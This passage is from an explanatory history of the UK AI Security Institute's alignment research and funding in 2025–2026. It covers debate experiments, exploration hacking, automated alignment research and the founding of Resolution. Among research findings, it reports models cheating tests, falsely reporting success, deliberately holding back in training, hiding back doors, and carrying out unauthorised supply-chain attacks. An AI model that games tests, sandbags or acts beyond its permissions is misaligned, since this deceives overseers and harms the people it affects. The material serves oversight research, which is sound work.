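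A possible alternative is to use several judges. In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris and others argued on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also identify evaluators' biases as a source of systematic error in scalable oversight.

### Experiments with people and models

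There appear to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 on prover-estimator debate or any other recursive debate. The available results are for simpler forms, in which two debaters exchange a few arguments about the whole question.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden document to quote from, which makes this a better test than many earlier ones of whether debate helps people judge a more knowledgeable system.

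People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. They started below 50% because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken general belief about the topic. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

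Carro and colleagues also tested juries. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result with human judges, but none of the group methods significantly helped the AI judges. When AI judges of the same kind discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse groups, the effect was reversed. This supports using a diverse jury, although the AI judges were weaker models.

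Debate clearly helped the people in this study, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Barnes argued in the 2025 forum discussion that experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether debate beats a baseline, and these debates fail that test.

Other work tests debate as a source of rewards for training. By Carro and colleagues' account, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In the study's runs, one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had recommended this kind of division of labour, but a single exchange like this does not test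 their theorem.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Engels and others compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but success rates in all four games fell as the model became stronger.

### Harm through correct answers

Another gap is that many tasks have a huge number of acceptable answers, so a misaligned model could choose among them to serve a hidden goal, even if a perfect judge checked every answer for correctness. A model advising on experiments might give sound advice every time but consistently steer researchers away from a flaw in their work. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by Pfau and Irving, suggests making the model choose in a suitably random way.

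Rewarding randomness alone is not enough, because a model writing code could satisfy the requirement by varying its variable names. Pfau and Irving instead propose a game in which Bob secretly chooses a test for "evil" answers and Alice then produces an answer. Alice wins if the test does not flag her answer. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that passes. If Alice favours one answer, Bob can choose a test that flags it and offer an alternative, so her best strategy is to spread her choices over all the good answers.

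With unlimited computing power, this would make at least half of her answers harmless, provided every harmful answer has a harmless one near it that scores about as well. Half is not enough to be safe, and Pfau and Irving treated the result as a starting point. They hoped that tests written as short prompts would ignore irrelevant variation and make training much faster, but they were unsure whether the game would work with realistic computing power.

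A critic objected that Bob could just as well choose tests that flag harmless answers, which would push an honest Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that Alice would have to satisfy so many different tests that she could not keep pursuing the same hidden goal from one task to the next. That might be enough when harm builds up slowly, but the reply included the concession that high-stakes uses would need much stronger assumptions. The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a capable person would do next, which requires cheap access to people who can do the work. Neither proposal seems ready for a system much more capable than its overseers. A similar problem could arise within debate, where debaters might hide information in their subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the problems that future protocols should address.

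### Finding bad behaviour before it happens

The sketch also needs evidence about what a model would do in situations that developers haven't tried. *Eliciting bad contexts*, from January 2025, describes a model that behaves well in one context but would misbehave in a related one, for instance by putting a back door in some code. The problem is to find that second context, and anyone can check a proposed solution by running the model on it.

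The post suggested looking for features inside the model that are linked to bad behaviour, then searching for text that activates them, but conceded that "None of these approaches work yet, alas." With enough effort, an attacker can make almost any model produce almost any output, so the existence of a bad context proves little. It is more useful to ask whether a model would produce bad output without someone forcing it, but the post did not define what counts as unforced. One reader added that a model may decide how to behave only after reasoning about a situation, so there may be no stored list of bad contexts to find.

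Researchers have made some progress on the search itself. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that edit a text so that it triggers a chosen internal feature or behaviour. They also improved an existing method with help from a language model and a second model that fills in missing passages, and the resulting texts had strong effects and natural wording. This helps when researchers already know what they are looking for, but a safety case would also need to cover bad behaviour that nobody has thought of.

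Exploration hacking is harder to catch because the evidence is what the model did not try. Besides the tests in the sketch, UK AISI proposed training a separate model to predict how much a system should gain from further exploration, and deliberately training models to hold back so that researchers could practise detecting it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) applies the second idea to models with 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with leading systems. Training them to resist reliably took careful design and many attempts, and a monitor could detect the resistance by reading their reasoning. This shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not that it arises by itself or that developers could detect it in a model that hid its reasoning.

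### Can AI do the remaining research?

One way to close the many remaining gaps would be to hand the work to AI systems. The team had been interested in this from the start, and by May 2025 it had published one post on the subject, about automating interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A year later, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail disastrously even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to sabotage it.

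In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, AI agents that developers believe to be safe study the next, slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, that agent joins the research on its successor. The researchers worry that the estimate could be wrong even when confidence in it is high.

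Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success. Others depend on judgement, and people get some of these systematically wrong. An example is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one. Scientists have often made such mistakes and corrected them later, as physicists did with the luminiferous aether. But alignment researchers may not be able to learn from a mistaken safety estimate, because the developer may already have deployed the dangerous system.

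Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI mistakes will be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't expect, use arguments that nobody can follow, and produce far more papers than anyone can check. Current models already show signs of carelessness or worse. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the claim that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones is mostly a prediction.

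The more original part of the argument is about combining results that are each sound. Suppose ten papers all give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them are misleading if it is, that chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same training data and weights are likely to share assumptions, some of which will be hard to spot.

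This is also a problem for debate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols assume a simple way of combining subclaims, whereas a safety estimate has to combine uncertain judgements that depend on each other in complicated ways. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate, published two months later, is at best a partial answer. It lets Bob express such dependence between the subclaims of a single split, but the bound on his computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and the players still need an agreed rule for combining them.

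Bowkis and colleagues propose testing research agents on problems whose answers someone else knows. Non-experts could use an oversight method on questions that experts can settle, or agents could try to predict the results of research completed after their training data ends. Another team could hide errors in a collection of papers and measure how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that a second agent could predict the original findings from them. People would have much less to check, but they would have to trust that the new studies had not left out important evidence.

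## The Alignment Project and the departure of the team's leaders, July 2025 to December 2026

The alignment team had planned from the start to pay outside specialists to work on gaps like these. On 30 July 2025, the government launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for this work.

### The launch and the list of problems

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would also back companies that worked on alignment. The partners included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

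The reason Irving gave for the fund was that highly capable misaligned systems could act in ways no one could control. In their announcement, the ministers also made an economic case, that solving alignment would remove lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to people adopting AI.

Seven advisers were to guide the fund's direction, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. In statements AISI published on the fund's website, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, endorsed the team's interest in provable guarantees. Lincoln argued that a solution to alignment has to hold up under optimisation pressure, when a powerful search process may find any loophole.

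AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI broke these down into problems for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a complexity theorist could go straight to the relevant part. It ordered the problems roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Hilton posted the sections on a forum on 1 August 2025, under headings such as probabilistic methods, and benchmark design and evaluation.

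The team wrote in the Alignment Project's introduction to these posts that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It acknowledged that some areas had more detail only because its own staff and collaborators had worked on them, which is why so many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate. Applicants could propose something else, but a newcomer would have found the clearest problems in the areas the team already favoured, so the list probably steered people towards debate whether or not the team intended it.

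### The first round

AISI announced the results in February 2026. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty were successful, at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The successful projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

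New partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000.

The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The three that AISI described in detail have little in common.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Part of the work is to track where web text comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that a model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human writing. LawZero is also building two components, one to propose hypotheses and one to check them, which communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which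 should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue a hidden agenda. As in debate, one component examines another's claims, but safety depends on the checker not having goals rather than on two players competing to win.

Bengio is also one of the fund's advisers. AISI did not say in its announcement how it handled this connection when it assessed LawZero's proposal.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design and information design to alignment. In mechanism design, an economist chooses the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result, as in an auction where bidders do best by revealing what the item is worth to them. Information design concerns what each player gets to know. Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying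 what a system should remember, since a company can reset an AI system in a way it can't reset an employee. For example, it could ask an agent a question, reset it, ask again and compare the answers. The safety case sketch also relied on resets, so it could use a theory of when forgetting helps.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, based on an idea from physics. Friction makes a rolling ball stop in whichever hollow it happens to reach. Without friction, the ball keeps moving, and under the right conditions physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each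 place. The weights in Energy Conserving Descent should likewise follow a known probability distribution.

Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at larger scale and try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This problem is close to the weakest part of the sketch's first claim, which was showing that training had levelled off in the right place. But knowing the distribution helps only if researchers can also tell which solutions are aligned, and the optimiser does not provide that information.

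AISI posted nothing on its *Blog* about the grantees' findings between the February announcement and late October 2026. Eight months is a short time for academic research, and the grantees may well publish elsewhere first.

### How much money, and whose

When the fund launched, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* said it "pales in comparison" with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. The article also noted that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, less than the roughly $20 million with which the Alignment Project started.

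That second comparison soon went out of date. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. This covers much more than alignment research, but it committed $352 million in August alone, compared with about $36 million (£27 million) for the entire Alignment Project. A recent $10 million grant will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, an aim much like the Alignment Project's.

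Another concern is that AI companies fund some of the research. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total, Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners, and one of the advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. These companies would benefit if the research made their current methods look adequate, but Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said it contributed because "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". AISI describes a selection process involving its own staff, outside reviewers and the moderation board, but not the donors. However, neither AISI nor the government said in February whether donors could direct their money to particular projects. The three projects AISI described do not look like work that a company would commission to defend its products.

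### The missing second round

In February, AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August, it had written on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was mainly for work on topics such as cyberattacks, misuse and safeguards. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*, and its maximum was a fifth of the Alignment Project's.

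AISI gave no reason for the change. Several of the alignment team's leaders left between the two notices, but the timing alone does not show that this caused the change. The money may instead have run out. In February the government described the £27 million as available through the fund, with a second round still to come. AISI described it as already awarded in a June job advert, *Chief Research Officer*, and on the fund's website in August. If the first round used all of it, a second would have needed new donations.

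### Irving's departure and the founding of Resolution

In May 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave AISI. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there while continuing to advise AISI. By then he spent about a fifth of his time on alignment and the rest advising teams across the institute.

He wrote that his reasons for joining still applied and that he had seen many cases where technical research informed important policy choices. Soon after he arrived, he helped get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. More recently, AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model had attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. He added that much of the influence was behind the scenes and therefore hard for outsiders to judge. He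 also thought that the room for useful government action had recently grown and that bureaucracy had in many ways become less of an obstacle. He encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported the nonprofit's launch in *Import AI 461* on 15 June 2026. It was then called Sequent and was soon renamed Resolution. Irving founded it with Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI's alignment team, and with Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn and generalise, to alignment. More researchers from both groups joined them. The founders planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. They describe the Alignment Project as a £30 million fund, whereas AISI's figure is "over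 £27 million"; they may have rounded up.

They initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving, which called this its largest AI safety grant so far, will be the only funder at first. The full amount is more than four times what the Alignment Project had for 60 projects.

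### The case for one large organisation

Resolution's founders want to pursue many approaches to alignment at once, because they think no single one is likely to work. If one succeeds, people will have good reasons, before training a superintelligent system, to expect that it will be safe. The founders think the mostly experimental programmes at AI companies will not provide such reasons. Asymptotic guarantees remain part of the plan. The founders intend to prove them under stated assumptions about training, not for neural networks, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

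The strongest reason they give for putting these approaches in one organisation is that one can fill a gap in another. For example, learning theory may predict whether training will reach the safe equilibria that debate depends on. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training but not what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight could supply. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have about six chances to make connections like these.

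This approach differs from the Alignment Project's. The team's 2025 agenda assumed that specialists in different places could work in parallel if the problem was mapped well enough. Resolution's founders now emphasise having people in the same building, talking regularly. The two approaches can coexist, and Resolution plans to use a small part of its grant to fund outside researchers. But several people who ran the fund evidently decided that their own time was better spent on Resolution's approach.

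Size also matters because AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an outside group that lacks expensive security, and because the founders expect most of their impact to come from automating research, which takes a lot of computing power. They argue that theory makes automation safer because proofs and experiments filter out bad ideas in different ways. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and each filter passes every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones. One filter would leave 99 bad ideas alongside the ten good ones, while two would leave about ten bad ones if their errors are independent.

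Irving and Pfau had warned a month earlier, with other researchers, that errors in automated alignment research might be shared and hard to find. Resolution's founders cite that warning and say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

They also explain why they did not join an AI company. If they find only obstacles, they "might need to yell", which is easier from outside, and they repeat Irving's criticism that safety research at the companies is too narrow. These are reasons to be independent of the companies, but AISI is too, so they do not explain why the work could not have continued there. Irving's family reasons explain his move. The founders' wish to build a large organisation devoted to alignment theory may explain the rest, since AISI has to cover many other risks.

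The founders concede that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that Resolution will compete for them without training many beginners. Some of its recruits also have doubts. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen introduced a group of five who study the basic theory of minds and agents. He thinks their work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that efforts to delay or stop the race towards it are generally more important than technical safety research. Before joining, he worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable. His best guess is that it will avoid such research, but he wrote that readers should not take the group's arrival as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

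### Alignment work at AISI since June 2026

AISI's leadership changed over the same months. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete had become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, and that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Burnikell had previously led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Jade Leung gave up her full-time role as Chief Technology Officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors at the end of November.

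In June, AISI had advertised for a Chief Research Officer to lead the institute alongside the director and choose its technical priorities. It is unclear whether anyone has taken the job. *Current openings at AI Security Institute* shows that in October AISI was also inviting potential research directors to express interest.

It is also unclear who leads the alignment work. Hilton still described himself as Head of Alignment at AISI in May 2026. In March, AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* had also named him as the hiring manager for a new team. That team would work out in detail how AI agents could cause harm, for example by escaping human control, and what the government could do about it. The advert described the alignment team as a separate group that the new team would work with. By October, AISI was advertising under the heading "Alignment" for someone to lead the risk-modelling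 work, which suggests that it had brought the two teams closer together.

Resolution's founders did not name Hilton or Buhl among the founding team, but they did not name every AISI researcher who joined them, so their announcement does not show where either went. Buhl's position at the end of 2026 is not clear from public sources.

Most of the alignment-related work AISI has published since June is testing. Its Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in models and safeguards, found cheating in all of AISI's evaluations of models' hacking abilities. It also found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. During a routine AISI cybersecurity test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published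 a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

None of these posts is about debate or asymptotic guarantees. This is only weak evidence that AISI has dropped the theoretical work, because the alignment team had usually published that work in papers and forum posts rather than on AISI's blog. AISI was still hiring researchers for an Alignment Red Team in October, so it had not given up alignment research altogether.

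In August, AISI was still offering grantees support from its alignment team, including an expert researcher they could discuss ideas with throughout a project. It did not name who would provide this support. Unless AISI has replaced those who left for Resolution, a smaller team now has 60 projects to support.
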